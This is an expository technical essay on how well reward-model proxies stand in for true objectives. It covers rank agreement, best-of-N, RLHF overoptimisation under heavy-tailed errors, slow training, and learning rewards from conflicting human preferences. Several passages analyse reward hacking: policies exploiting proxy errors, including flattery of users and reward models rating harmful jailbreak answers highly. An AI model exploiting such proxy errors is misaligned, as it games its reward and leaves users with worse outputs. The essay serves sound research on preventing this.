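The win rate measures how often one output beats another, not by how much. A proxy that orders nearly all pairs correctly can therefore raise the win rate and still lower the average true value of the outputs. A perfect ordering prevents this drop in best-of-N. In reinforcement learning, it guarantees only that the policy that best solves the training objective is at least as good as the reference policy. Training can still make the policy worse before it reaches that optimum, or take too long to reach it.

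### Winning more often, doing worse on average

Suppose the worst 0.1% of outputs are worth −1,000 each, perhaps because they recommend a lethal dose of a drug, and every other output is worth the share of outputs that are worse than it, a number between 0 and 1. A proxy that ranks the worst 0.1% on top and orders everything else correctly has a pairwise accuracy of 99.8% and a τ of 0.996.

| N | True win rate | Mean true value |
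|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | −1.3 |
| 16 | 0.93 | −15 |
| 100 | 0.90 | −94 |

Best-of-16 wins 93% of its comparisons, but 1.6% of its batches contain a disastrous output, and it always returns that one.

High rank agreement does limit the loss in expected value if the true values cannot differ by more than a known amount R. Whenever best-of-N misses the best output in a batch, the output it returns and the best one form a discordant pair. A batch has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability of a miss is at most N(N − 1)/2 times the discordance rate, and a miss lowers the true value by at most R. For 16 outputs and this proxy, the expected loss compared with a perfect proxy is at most 0.24 · R. This bound is useful if R is 1, but not if R is 1,001, and pairwise preferences alone don't determine R.

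Sriraman and Block prove that no selection method avoids this problem. However small the proxy's pairwise error, there are cases in which a method that relies on its scores falls short of a comparison policy by an arbitrarily large amount. In their construction, the proxy gives the same top score to a group of outputs, for example 10% of the total, and zero to the rest. Most outputs in the group are worth a million each, but a hidden subset, 0.1% of all outputs, is worth nothing, like everything outside the group. The scores don't distinguish this subset from the rest of the group, so for any method, the subset can be placed where it receives at least 1% of the method's choices from the group. The method then falls short of the comparison policy by at least 10,000, and the shortfall grows without limit as the value of the good outputs increases.

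This proposition concerns a missed gain rather than harm, since a method that picks at random from the group averages 990,000, while the reference policy averages 99,000. Selection does harm only if the overrated outputs are worse than average, as in the first example.

### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty in RLHF may not keep such outputs rare. They write the proxy's score as the true reward plus an error, and examine how often the error is very large. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

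For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy could raise the probability of an error above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. This would raise the average score by 15 at a KL divergence of only 0.02. Raising the probability of an error above a million to one in 100,000 would also raise the average by 15, at a KL divergence of 0.0003. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. Because such a policy hardly differs from the reference policy, it hardly improves the average true reward if that reward is light-tailed. If the error is instead normally distributed, a KL divergence of 0.02 can raise its average by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

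Selection by rank has the same problem. Suppose a method returns only outputs with a proxy score above a threshold, and the error is independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error's tail is heavy enough compared with the true reward's, the average true reward falls back to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. The highest scores then come almost entirely from large errors. Dividing all errors by 1,000 would bring τ close to 1, but the average would still fall back to the same level, only at a higher threshold. If the independent errors have sufficiently light tails and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward instead grows without bound.

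El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the problem, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Here too, which form occurs depends on the tail of the error, the difference between measure and goal. The assumption that the error is independent of the goal is doubtful for reward models, which tend to overrate particular kinds of answer. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption and find that dependence does not change the outcome when both the goal and the error have light tails. However, they give an example with a heavy-tailed error in which overoptimisation occurs.

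Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models. One, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 outputs of a Llama chat model. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that returned the best sequence 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average score, at a KL divergence of about 13, so the loophole had no practical use there. These results are direct evidence about the scores but only indirect evidence about the errors. A reward model with bounded scores cannot have a heavy upper tail, but it can still rank a disastrous output first.

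### What a perfect ordering secures

For each prompt, the RLHF objective with a KL penalty of strength λ has the exact solution

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/λ),

where r̂ is the reward model's score. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, call this an exponential tilt of the reference policy. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, points out what it means for a pair of outputs. If both are equally likely under the reference policy, the one with the higher proxy score ends up more likely, whichever is truly better.

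If the proxy's ordering is perfect, the weight w(y) = exp(r̂(y)/λ) is an increasing function of the true reward. The average true reward under the solution is

E_ref[r*] + Cov_ref(w, r*)/E_ref[w].

The covariance cannot be negative because it is half the average of (w(y) − w(y′)) · (r*(y) − r*(y′)), where y and y′ are two outputs drawn from the reference policy. This product is never negative, since both factors have the same sign. The expected true reward therefore cannot fall, for any prompt or any λ, and neither can the win rate. The result holds even with disastrous outputs or heavy tails, as long as the averages are finite.

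In evolutionary search, selecting by the true ranking can make the objective worse, so Akimoto could not assume that a correct ordering improves expected value. A Gaussian search distribution can only move and stretch as a whole, while the formula above sets the probability of each output separately. A language model's outputs share parameters, so it lies somewhere between these two cases and may not reach the formula's exact solution.

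The size of the improvement depends on how far apart the reward model's scores are. Suppose two equally likely outputs have true rewards 0 and 1, and λ = 0.1. If the reward model also scores them 0 and 1, the solution returns the better output 99.995% of the time. If it scores them 0 and 0.01, the ordering is still perfect, but the solution returns the better output only 52% of the time.

The guarantee does not hold when the ordering is only almost perfect. In a model that Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse, good outputs have a true reward of 0 and a score of 0, while rare bad outputs have a true reward of −1 and a positive score. If the bad outputs make up 0.1% of the reference policy and score 1, the proxy's mean squared error is only 0.004, but at λ = 0.1 the solution returns bad outputs 96% of the time.

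### Gradient training can lower the true reward

Training does not jump to the solution. It changes the policy in small steps that raise the average score. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study this process in simplified policies, of which the simplest gives every output y its own adjustable number θ_y, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, so that π(y) is proportional to exp(θ_y). With very small steps and no KL penalty, each logit changes at the rate

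π(y) · (r̂(y) − mean r̂),

where the mean is the policy's current average. Outputs that score above average gain, but common ones gain faster than rare ones. Changing a logit by a small amount changes the expected true reward by π(y) · (r*(y) − mean r*) times that amount. Multiplying the two expressions and adding over all outputs gives the rate at which the expected true reward changes:

Σ π(y)² · (r̂(y) − mean r̂) · (r*(y) − mean r*).

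Because of the square, this is not a covariance, and it can be negative under a perfect ordering. Here is a case with 102 outputs:

| Outputs | Probability | True reward | Proxy score | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bad ones | 0.002 each | 0 | 0 | +0.00004 in total |
| one mediocre | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.99 | −0.00278 |
| one excellent | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | +0.00045 |

The expected true reward starts to fall even though the proxy never puts two outputs in the wrong order. The mediocre output's proxy score is well above the average of 0.79, but its true reward is slightly below the average of 0.125. Its term in the sum is therefore negative, and the output is so common that this term makes the total negative too, at −0.0023. By the time the mediocre output has a probability of 95%, the excellent one has dropped from 5% to about 1%, and the expected true reward from 0.125 to 0.106.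 A KL penalty does not prevent the initial fall, because its gradient is zero at the reference policy. Yet the exact solution of the penalised objective with λ = 0.1 has an expected true reward of 0.162, higher than the initial 0.125.

In theory, the policy recovers. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) proves that this kind of softmax training eventually converges to the highest-scoring output, under conditions that hold when every output has its own logit. If the ordering is perfect, that output is also the truly best one. In this example, though, recovery would take longer than any feasible training run, because an output that has become rare gains probability very slowly.

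The spacing of the scores causes the problem. If the proxy's scores equalled the true rewards, the sum would consist of squares and could not be negative; in the example, it would be +0.0023. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre output a score of 0 does even better at first, with +0.0028, although it scores the mediocre and bad outputs the same.

Shang and colleagues prove that the advantage of such an error can be very large. Even when trained on the true reward, a policy can get stuck on a mediocre output that starts out much more likely than the best one. The time it stays stuck grows without limit as the best output's initial probability shrinks. A proxy that gives the mediocre output the lowest score avoids this delay. They saw the same effect when training the language model Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start,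 giving half the reward for meeting a single constraint could leave the model satisfying only the easy one, while rewarding it only for meeting both let it learn both. This did not happen in every such case, and when the constraints were about equally easy, either reward tended to work.

Scaling by probability also protects against some wrong scores. Shang and colleagues prove that wrong scores on sufficiently improbable outputs have almost no effect over a training run of fixed length. The overrated 0.1% of outputs that dominate the exact solution would therefore gain probability only slowly under this kind of training. It is uncertain how far this applies to real language models, because training a neural network to raise the probability of one output also raises the probability of similar ones.

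The natural gradient, which IGO uses, removes the extra factor of π. Each logit then changes at the rate r̂(y) − mean r̂, and the expected true reward changes at the rate

Σ π(y) · (r̂(y) − mean r̂) · (r*(y) − mean r*) = Cov(r̂, r*),

which is never negative under a perfect ordering. In the example it is +0.025. After training for a time t, the policy is exactly the solution of the RLHF objective with λ = 1/t, so every policy along the way is at least as good as the reference policy. For language models this remedy is out of reach. As Razin and colleagues note, it requires inverting a matrix with as many rows and columns as the model has parameters.

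### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model that orders outputs perfectly can also fail by making training very slow. The logits move in proportion to score differences, so the policy barely changes if the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the outputs the policy is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues measure these differences by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the policy's outputs to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two outputs sampled independently from the policy.

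Their first theorem covers language models that generate text token by token. It says that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of the order of

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

This holds for both the proxy reward and the true reward, with or without a KL penalty. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the lower bound on the training time is ten times higher. The proof must also rule out a gradient that starts small but grows quickly during training, so Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives of the objective are small too.

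The second theorem, for policies with a separate logit for each output, compares two reward models. The first orders every pair correctly but gives all likely outputs nearly the same score, and training with it can take arbitrarily long. The second gives a high score to one good output and low scores to all the others, which it ranks in reverse. With 1,000 outputs, it orders at most 0.2% of pairs correctly, so its τ is about −0.996. Training with it still improves the policy by the desired amount in a time roughly proportional to 1/p, where p is the initial probability of the good output. This second model would be terrible for best-of-N, which would return the worst output of every batch that does not contain the good one.

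At almost any level of accuracy, policies improve quickly when trained with some reward models and slowly with others. The theorem does not imply that accuracy makes a reward model worse. Which reward models work faster also depends on the starting policy. A third theorem describes two reward models and two groups of starting policies, where the first group improves quickly with one model and arbitrarily slowly with the other, and the reverse is true for the second group.

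To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with the five reward models mentioned earlier, again using another reward model as the true reward. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order, and also trained on the true reward itself. All rewards were on a common scale.

| Reward used for training | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Reward variance |
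|---|---|---|
| five learned reward models | 59–66% | 0.31–0.63 |
| true reward, compressed | 100% | 0.11 |
| true reward | 100% | 0.26 |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on a learned reward model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general.

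Accuracy mattered more later in training. With a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall. More accurate models tended to reach a given true reward at a lower KL divergence. In a second experiment with four public reward models, one had the highest variance for every policy, and training on it raised its score the most, but it was inaccurate and its score rose without a matching rise in the true reward.

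Multiplying all scores by a constant to raise their variance did not change the pattern in preliminary experiments. A factor of 10 raises the variance by a factor of 100, which would speed up training if the gradients were exact. But real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled outputs, and the multiplication also amplifies the noise in that estimate.

### Measures that use the sizes of scores

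Since ranks cannot bound the expected reward, some researchers measure a proxy's quality from the scores themselves. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the ordinary correlation r between proxy and true reward on the reference policy's outputs. They prove that for any policy π that produces only outputs the reference policy could produce,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

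Both gains are changes in average reward relative to the reference policy, measured in standard deviations. χ² measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and equals the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1 over the policy's own outputs. With r = 0.9, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 2, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.43 standard deviations. At χ² = 6 the bound is below zero, so it no longer guarantees that the true reward rose.

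The correlation depends on the size of differences in value, which does not affect τ. The proxy that ranks disastrous outputs first has a τ of 0.996, but if it scores each output by its place in the ranking, its correlation with the true value is −0.05. It would then not count as a proxy under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which requires a positive correlation. In the example with 102 outputs, the ordering is perfect but the correlation is 0.31.

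A χ² penalty also removes a weakness that a KL penalty has when errors are heavy-tailed. Raising the probability of an extreme error from one in a trillion to one in a thousand adds only 0.02 to the KL divergence but about a million to the χ² divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties in RLHF, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The reference policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and a χ² penalty to 16.94. The difference between the penalties is small compared with the spread between runs. Both results also use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer could not observe directly.

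The theorem faces the same obstacle, because estimating r requires numerical true rewards for a sample of outputs, and pairwise preferences do not provide them. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) relies less on any one proxy by training the policy against the whole set of proxies that are sufficiently correlated with the true reward.

Dandapanthula and colleagues derive a bound from the size of the errors, assuming that training reaches the exact solution of the RLHF objective. Let ρ be the distribution from which they draw outputs to check the proxy. Compared with the best possible policy, the loss on the objective, with the true reward in place of the proxy, is at most

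1/(2λ) · (coverage factor) · Var_ρ(r* − r̂).

The coverage factor is the largest ratio of an output's probability under the trained policy, the ideal policy or any policy between them to its probability under ρ. In the model with 0.1% bad outputs, checking the reference policy's outputs gives an error variance of only 0.004 but a coverage factor of 957. The bound on the loss is 19, and the actual loss is 1.6. The small error variance is misleading here because the loss can still be large when the coverage factor is high.

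Their remedy is to have experts label outputs that the trained policy might favour, and to correct the proxy with those labels before training. Suppose the bad 0.1% consists of 100 different outputs, and each label corrects only the output it belongs to. Even after 71,000 labels on the reference policy's outputs, training would very probably produce a policy that returns bad outputs more than 70% of the time. With their sampling method, about 1,500 labels would almost certainly correct all 100 bad outputs. The method assumes that the proxy's errors are limited in size, which is usually impossible to verify. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery of the user, the method reduced the exploitation of proxy errors, while labels on ordinary outputs did not.

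Shang and colleagues instead adjust the accuracy measure. They do not count a misordered pair as an error if the worse output scores below the policy's average, since training will usually make that output less likely. The adjusted measure predicted training results somewhat better than plain accuracy did, though its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4.

### Training on ranks and comparisons

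The opposite response is to use the sizes of the scores as little as possible in training. In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) train a reward model that reads two answers together and gives the probability that one is better. During reinforcement learning, the policy's reward is the probability that its answer beats a fixed reference answer to the same prompt. Language models often favour whichever answer comes first, so Xu and colleagues score each pair in both orders and average the results.

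This reward lies between 0 and 1, and it levels off. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 3 over the reference answer gives a reward of 0.95, and increasing the lead to 10 adds only another 0.05. The policy therefore gains little reward by raising an already high score. Xu and colleagues report better results than with standard RLHF on internal and public tests. But the method still depends on the sizes of the probabilities, and a confidently wrong comparison gives the full reward.

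A reward based purely on rank would be the share of the reference policy's outputs that score lower. Its average is the policy's win rate as judged by the proxy. With λ = 0.1, the exact solution of the RLHF objective then makes no output more than about ten times as likely as before, and its win rate by the proxy's judgement is 0.90. The argument about overrated outputs that limits the damage in best-of-N applies here too, and gives

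true win rate ≥ 0.90 − 10(1 − τ)/4.

This is above ½ if τ exceeds 0.84, which is about the same threshold as for best-of-10. So a τ measured on the reference policy's outputs can guarantee a higher win rate for reinforcement learning if training uses ranks and reaches the exact solution.

This solution still cannot guarantee a higher expected value. With the proxy that ranks the disastrous 0.1% on top, it has a true win rate of 0.89, but it returns a disastrous output 1% of the time, and the mean value falls from −0.5 to about −9. Replacing scores with ranks doesn't make ordinary gradient training safe either. In the example with 102 outputs, it only just stops the initial fall in true reward. If the mediocre output's true reward were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the expected true reward would still fall, even though the proxy orders every pair correctly.

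## What ordering does a reward model learn from human preferences?

The guarantees so far take the τ between proxy and true objective as given. For a reward model, that τ depends on the training data, which contain people's choices between outputs but no true rewards. If the choices reflect one true reward plus random error, a model trained on enough of them learns that reward's order. If people want different things, the standard method orders outputs by how often they win comparisons, which can differ from both the majority's order and the order of average benefit. The model also learns any biases that annotators share, and more data doesn't remove them.

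### One true reward

Suppose every output has a single true score. Each annotator misjudges each score by a random amount and chooses the output that seems better. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows that these choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly if the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail.

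The model is harder to fit to outputs than to sports teams, which play each other repeatedly. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous language models, had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or about 26,000 per model. In a preference dataset, by contrast, most outputs appear in only one comparison, which is too few to score each output separately. The reward model has to infer an output's score from features it shares with other outputs. Sun and colleagues prove that this can work if the true reward is a smooth enough function of the numerical representation of prompt and output. Under that condition, a neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss recovers the true score differences over most of the space as the number of comparisons grows. The scores are then correct up to a constant, so their order is correct too.

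They also argue that exact scores are unnecessary. A reward model only needs to be order-consistent, which means that for any two outputs with different true rewards,

(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) · (r*(y) − r*(y′)) > 0.

This is enough for best-of-N, although the speed and course of reinforcement learning also depend on the sizes of the scores. Nobody can check the condition directly, because r* is unknown. Sun and colleagues therefore ask what agreement with the labels implies about it. They assume that people label a pair correctly more often when its true scores are further apart. Suppose the reward model agrees with at least a share 1 − δε of the labels, where ε is below 0.15, and the labels are right with a probability of at least √(1 − 3ε + ε²) + ε on all but a share κ of pairs. Then the reward model orders at least

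1 − 4ε − κ − δ

of all pairs correctly.

The conditions are demanding. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the model has to agree with 99.5% of labels, and people have to be right at least 97.3% of the time on nearly every pair. The guaranteed accuracy is then only 70%, minus κ. A simpler argument gives more. The model can misorder a pair only if it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong, so

true accuracy ≥ agreement with labels + accuracy of labels − 1.

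If the labels are 97.3% accurate overall, this guarantees 96.8% in the same example. But if the labels are 80% accurate and the model agrees with 75% of them, the guarantee falls to 55%, or a τ of 0.1.

Labels may well be that unreliable. Sun and colleagues calculate that, under the Bradley–Terry model with normally distributed differences in true score, labels are 67% accurate when the differences have a standard deviation of 1, 78% when it is 2 and 84% when it is 3.2. (They describe the variance as that of a single output's score, but the figures are correct for the variance of the difference.) A reward model with a τ of 1 would match only 67% to 84% of these labels.

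### How many comparisons, and which ones

Training on preferences amounts to maximising an estimate of τ. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2008), in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, define the ranking risk of a rule as the probability that it misorders a random pair. Without ties, this is the discordance rate (1 − τ)/2, so the rule with the lowest ranking risk has the highest τ. The best rule puts first whichever item is more likely to win, but it still has a positive risk when labels are noisy, because the risk is measured against observed labels.

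Clémençon and colleagues study choosing, from a set of rules, the one that misorders the fewest pairs in a sample of n labelled items. The chosen rule's risk exceeds that of the best rule in the set by at most the order of √(V/n), where V measures the complexity of the set. Cutting this excess to a tenth takes 100 times as much data. If the labels contain no errors and the set includes the true order, the excess shrinks almost as fast as V/n, so the same reduction takes only a little over ten times as much data.

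For items that are either good or bad, the paper proves a rate nearly as fast as the faster one, even with noisy labels, provided that the probability of being good is spread out across items. However, the proof relies on comparing each item with all the others. If each item appeared in only one pair, as most outputs do in preference data, the same argument would require these probabilities to differ by at least a fixed amount between any two items.

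Clear preferences help for another reason too. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, study the regret from always returning the output with the highest learned score, meaning the average true reward lost compared with the best output. A parameter α between 0 and 1 describes how clearly people prefer the best output to each alternative. They prove that

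regret ≤ constant × (squared error of the scores)^(1/(3 − 2α)).

If the squared error falls by a factor of 1,000, this bound falls by a factor of 10 when α = 0 and by almost 1,000 when α is close to 1. Small errors in the scores rarely change which output ranks first if the best one scores far above the others.

The squared error itself may fall slowly. Their bound on it for neural networks shrinks with the number of comparisons n like n^(−β/(d + 2β)), where d is the number of input features and β is the smoothness of the true reward. With ten features and β = 2, halving the bound takes 128 times as many comparisons. Language models use thousands of features, so reward models can learn from realistic amounts of data only if the true reward has a much simpler structure than this theory assumes.

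Developers can also choose which outputs people compare. A common method is to draw N outputs, ask for the best one and pair it with a rejected output. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns from such pairs when the choice of the best output is always right. If the rejected output is an independent draw from the same policy, the Bradley–Terry loss has an exact solution. When each individual output is rare, it is approximately

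r̂(y) = (N − 1) · log F(y) + constant,

where F(y) is the share of the policy's outputs that are no better than y. The order is correct, but the scores bunch together at the top. For N = 4, an output at the 50th percentile scores 2.1 points above one at the 25th, while the 99th percentile is only 0.3 above the 90th. Reinforcement learning with this reward model could therefore slow down once the policy mostly produces good outputs. If the rejected output is instead the worst of another N draws, the gap between the 99th and 90th percentiles grows to 7.2.

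In practice, the rejected output usually comes from the same batch as the chosen one. The chosen output is then always truly better, so the loss keeps falling as the score differences grow, and no finite scores minimize it. If the scores are bounded, the learned differences approach those of the independent case as N grows.

A larger N makes the differences bigger and so easier to learn, but it also concentrates the comparisons on a few top outputs, leaving the order of the rest uncertain. In a synthetic experiment by Pukdee and colleagues, a large N worked best with little data, but with 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. On real prompts, a large N again helped when data were scarce, but with more data a small N only caught up.

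A reward model's accuracy also depends on the quality of the candidate answers in its training data. Pukdee and colleagues trained a reward model to tell harmful answers from acceptable ones, and varied the mix of candidates. Accuracy rose when they added low-scoring answers and fell substantially when they added high-scoring ones. A dataset of mostly good answers can therefore leave the reward model poor at recognising bad ones, and a few bad outputs that it overrates are enough to make best-of-N harmful.

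### Random errors in the labels

Take the simplest kind of noise, in which each label flips with probability η regardless of the pair. If the reward model's true accuracy is A, its agreement with the labels is

A(1 − η) + (1 − A)η = A(1 − 2η) + η.

A reward model that agrees with 70% of the labels can therefore have a true accuracy of 90% (τ = 0.8) if a quarter of the labels are wrong, or 70% (τ = 0.4) if none are. In general, if a fraction η of the labels are wrong, the τ measured against the labels is (1 − 2η) times the true τ.

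Such noise doesn't change the order that the reward model learns from unlimited data, since better outputs still win more often. It only increases the number of labels needed. At η = 0.25, the labels carry half the signal, so reaching the same precision takes roughly four times as many.

The formula overstates a reward model's accuracy whenever the model errs more often on pairs with noisier labels. This happens in practice because both people and reward models make more errors on close pairs. Suppose half of all pairs are so clear that people and the reward model always get them right, and the other half are so close that people choose at random. On average, a quarter of the labels are wrong. The reward model agrees with 75% of the labels however it orders the close pairs, so the formula estimates its true accuracy as 100%. If the model also guesses on close pairs, its actual accuracy is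 75% and its τ is 0.5.

The rate at which annotators agree is not enough to determine how often a reward model orders pairs correctly. OpenAI reported in 2022 that the people who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If everyone errs independently and equally often on all pairs, this implies an error rate of 16%, and a perfect reward model would match 84% of the labels. But annotators would also agree 73% of the time if they all labelled 46% of pairs correctly and guessed at random on the rest. A perfect reward model would then match only 73% of the labels. For a model that matches 70%, the first assumption implies a true accuracy of 79%, while under the second it could be anywhere between 43% and 97%. A developer would need several labels for each pair to tell these cases apart, because they would show which pairs annotators disagree on.

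### People who want different things

Some disagreement comes from different preferences rather than error. Suppose 60% of people value output A at 1 and output B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. The average value is 0.6 for A and 4 for B. If everyone always chooses the output they value more, A wins 60% of comparisons, and the reward model scores A higher despite its lower average value.

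The data would look the same if the 40% valued B at only 1, but A would then be better on average. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that because of this ambiguity, no method can always recover the order of average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Inconsistent choices can help, because people choose more consistently when they care more. If each person's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model, the 60% choose A only 73% of the time, and the 40% almost always choose B. A then wins just 44% of comparisons, and the reward model ranks the two options correctly. But inconsistency doesn't always correct the ranking. In an example from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), 70% of people slightly prefer one option, which then wins at least 51% of comparisons, however much the other 30%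 would lose by it.

With more than two outputs, the learned ordering also depends on which other outputs people compare. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry loss orders outputs by their Borda count, a score from a voting rule that here equals the average probability that an output wins against the alternatives. At the minimum of the loss, each output's predicted number of wins equals its observed number, and a higher score means more predicted wins, so the output that wins more often gets the higher score.

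Here is an example in which everyone always chooses the output they value more:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of people | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to 40% of people | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average value | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Average probability of winning | 60% | 70% | 20% |

A majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C, and the average values give the same order. Yet the reward model puts B about 0.3 points ahead of A, because B always beats C, whereas A sometimes loses to it. If C made up less than 20% of the compared outputs, A would come first. A rule that minimised ranking risk would rank them A, B, C in either case, so the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't always lead to the highest τ. The 60% who prefer A could also exploit the Borda count by pretending to like C better than B, which would put A first.

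If the compared outputs come from the reference policy, however, an output's Borda count is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random output of that policy. This is the win rate computed from people's own judgements instead of r*. If a developer defines the true objective as this probability, the reward model learns exactly the right order, as long as the reference policy and the mix of people stay the same.

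Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count gives the same order as average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across outputs, have the same distribution for each output, and meet a further mild condition. Aouad and colleagues propose minimising the pairwise error instead of the Bradley–Terry loss. This recovers the order of average utility if the deviations are symmetric, meaning that for every group that likes an output more than average, a matching group likes it less by the same amount. The majority then always favours the output with the higher average utility. In a simulation with artificial users modelled on real people, their method reduced the share of misordered pairs from 12% to 8%, which raises τ from 0.76 to 0.84. It would still put A first in the example with the 60% and the 40%, because the deviations there are far from symmetric.

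Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility such problems can cost in the worst case. They scale each person's utilities to between 0 and 1 and assume that this person prefers x to y with probability σ(β · (u(x) − u(y))). A larger β means more consistent choices. At β = 5, someone who values one output at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time. The distortion of a method is the highest possible ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that the method achieves. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

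(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10.

Suppose 20% of people value one special output at 1 and every other output at 0, while the other 80% value the special output at 0 and every other output at 0.1. At β = 5, the special output wins almost exactly half of its comparisons against each of the others. The comparison data therefore don't distinguish it from them, although its average utility is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08.

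Without a KL constraint, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of this limit, or about 6.4 for β = 5. When the policy must stay close to the reference policy, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. In an example by Gölz and colleagues, people compare two outputs, a and b, almost exclusively with a third output c, which nearly everyone prefers to both. Suppose that β = 10, that most people value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, and that one person in 5,000 values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. These few people make b win against c slightly more often than a does, so b gets the higher score, although the average utility of a is 500 times as high. This does no harm if the policy can return c. But if the reference policy almost never produces c, RLHF has to choose between a and b, and it chooses b. The example requires the outputs in the preference data to be very different from those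 the reference policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get when the two match.

Giving annotators conflicting instructions has the same effect as using annotators who disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. The model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels, but the second model was no better than chance at predicting which answer was more helpful. To reduce this problem, they estimated a distribution of scores for each answer and ranked answers by its low end, which penalises answers that some labels favour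 and others reject. One version of this method lowered the share of jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Sometimes there is no majority order to learn. Suppose a third of people rank three outputs, from best to worst, as A, B, C, another third as B, C, A, and the rest as C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a Condorcet cycle. Any ranking contradicts the majority on at least one of the three pairs, so its accuracy is at most 67% and its τ at most 1/3. Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss gives all three outputs the same score.

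*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if no pair is exactly tied, scores can match the majority on every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. It also proves that, if at least three annotators each rank all the outputs at random, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of outputs grows. The same holds if some outputs are better than others, as long as the differences stay within fixed limits.

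A single cycle among thousands of outputs hardly matters for τ, though, so the share of triples that are cyclic is more informative. Any ranking misorders at least one pair in each cyclic triple, and with n outputs, each pair belongs to n − 2 triples. If a share c of all triples is cyclic, every ranking contradicts the majority on at least c/3 of all pairs, and its τ is at most 1 − 2c/3. For three outputs, Liu and colleagues find that about 6% of all possible mixes of opinion produce a cycle. If 6% of triples were cyclic, every ranking would misorder at least 2% of pairs, and τ could not exceed 0.96.

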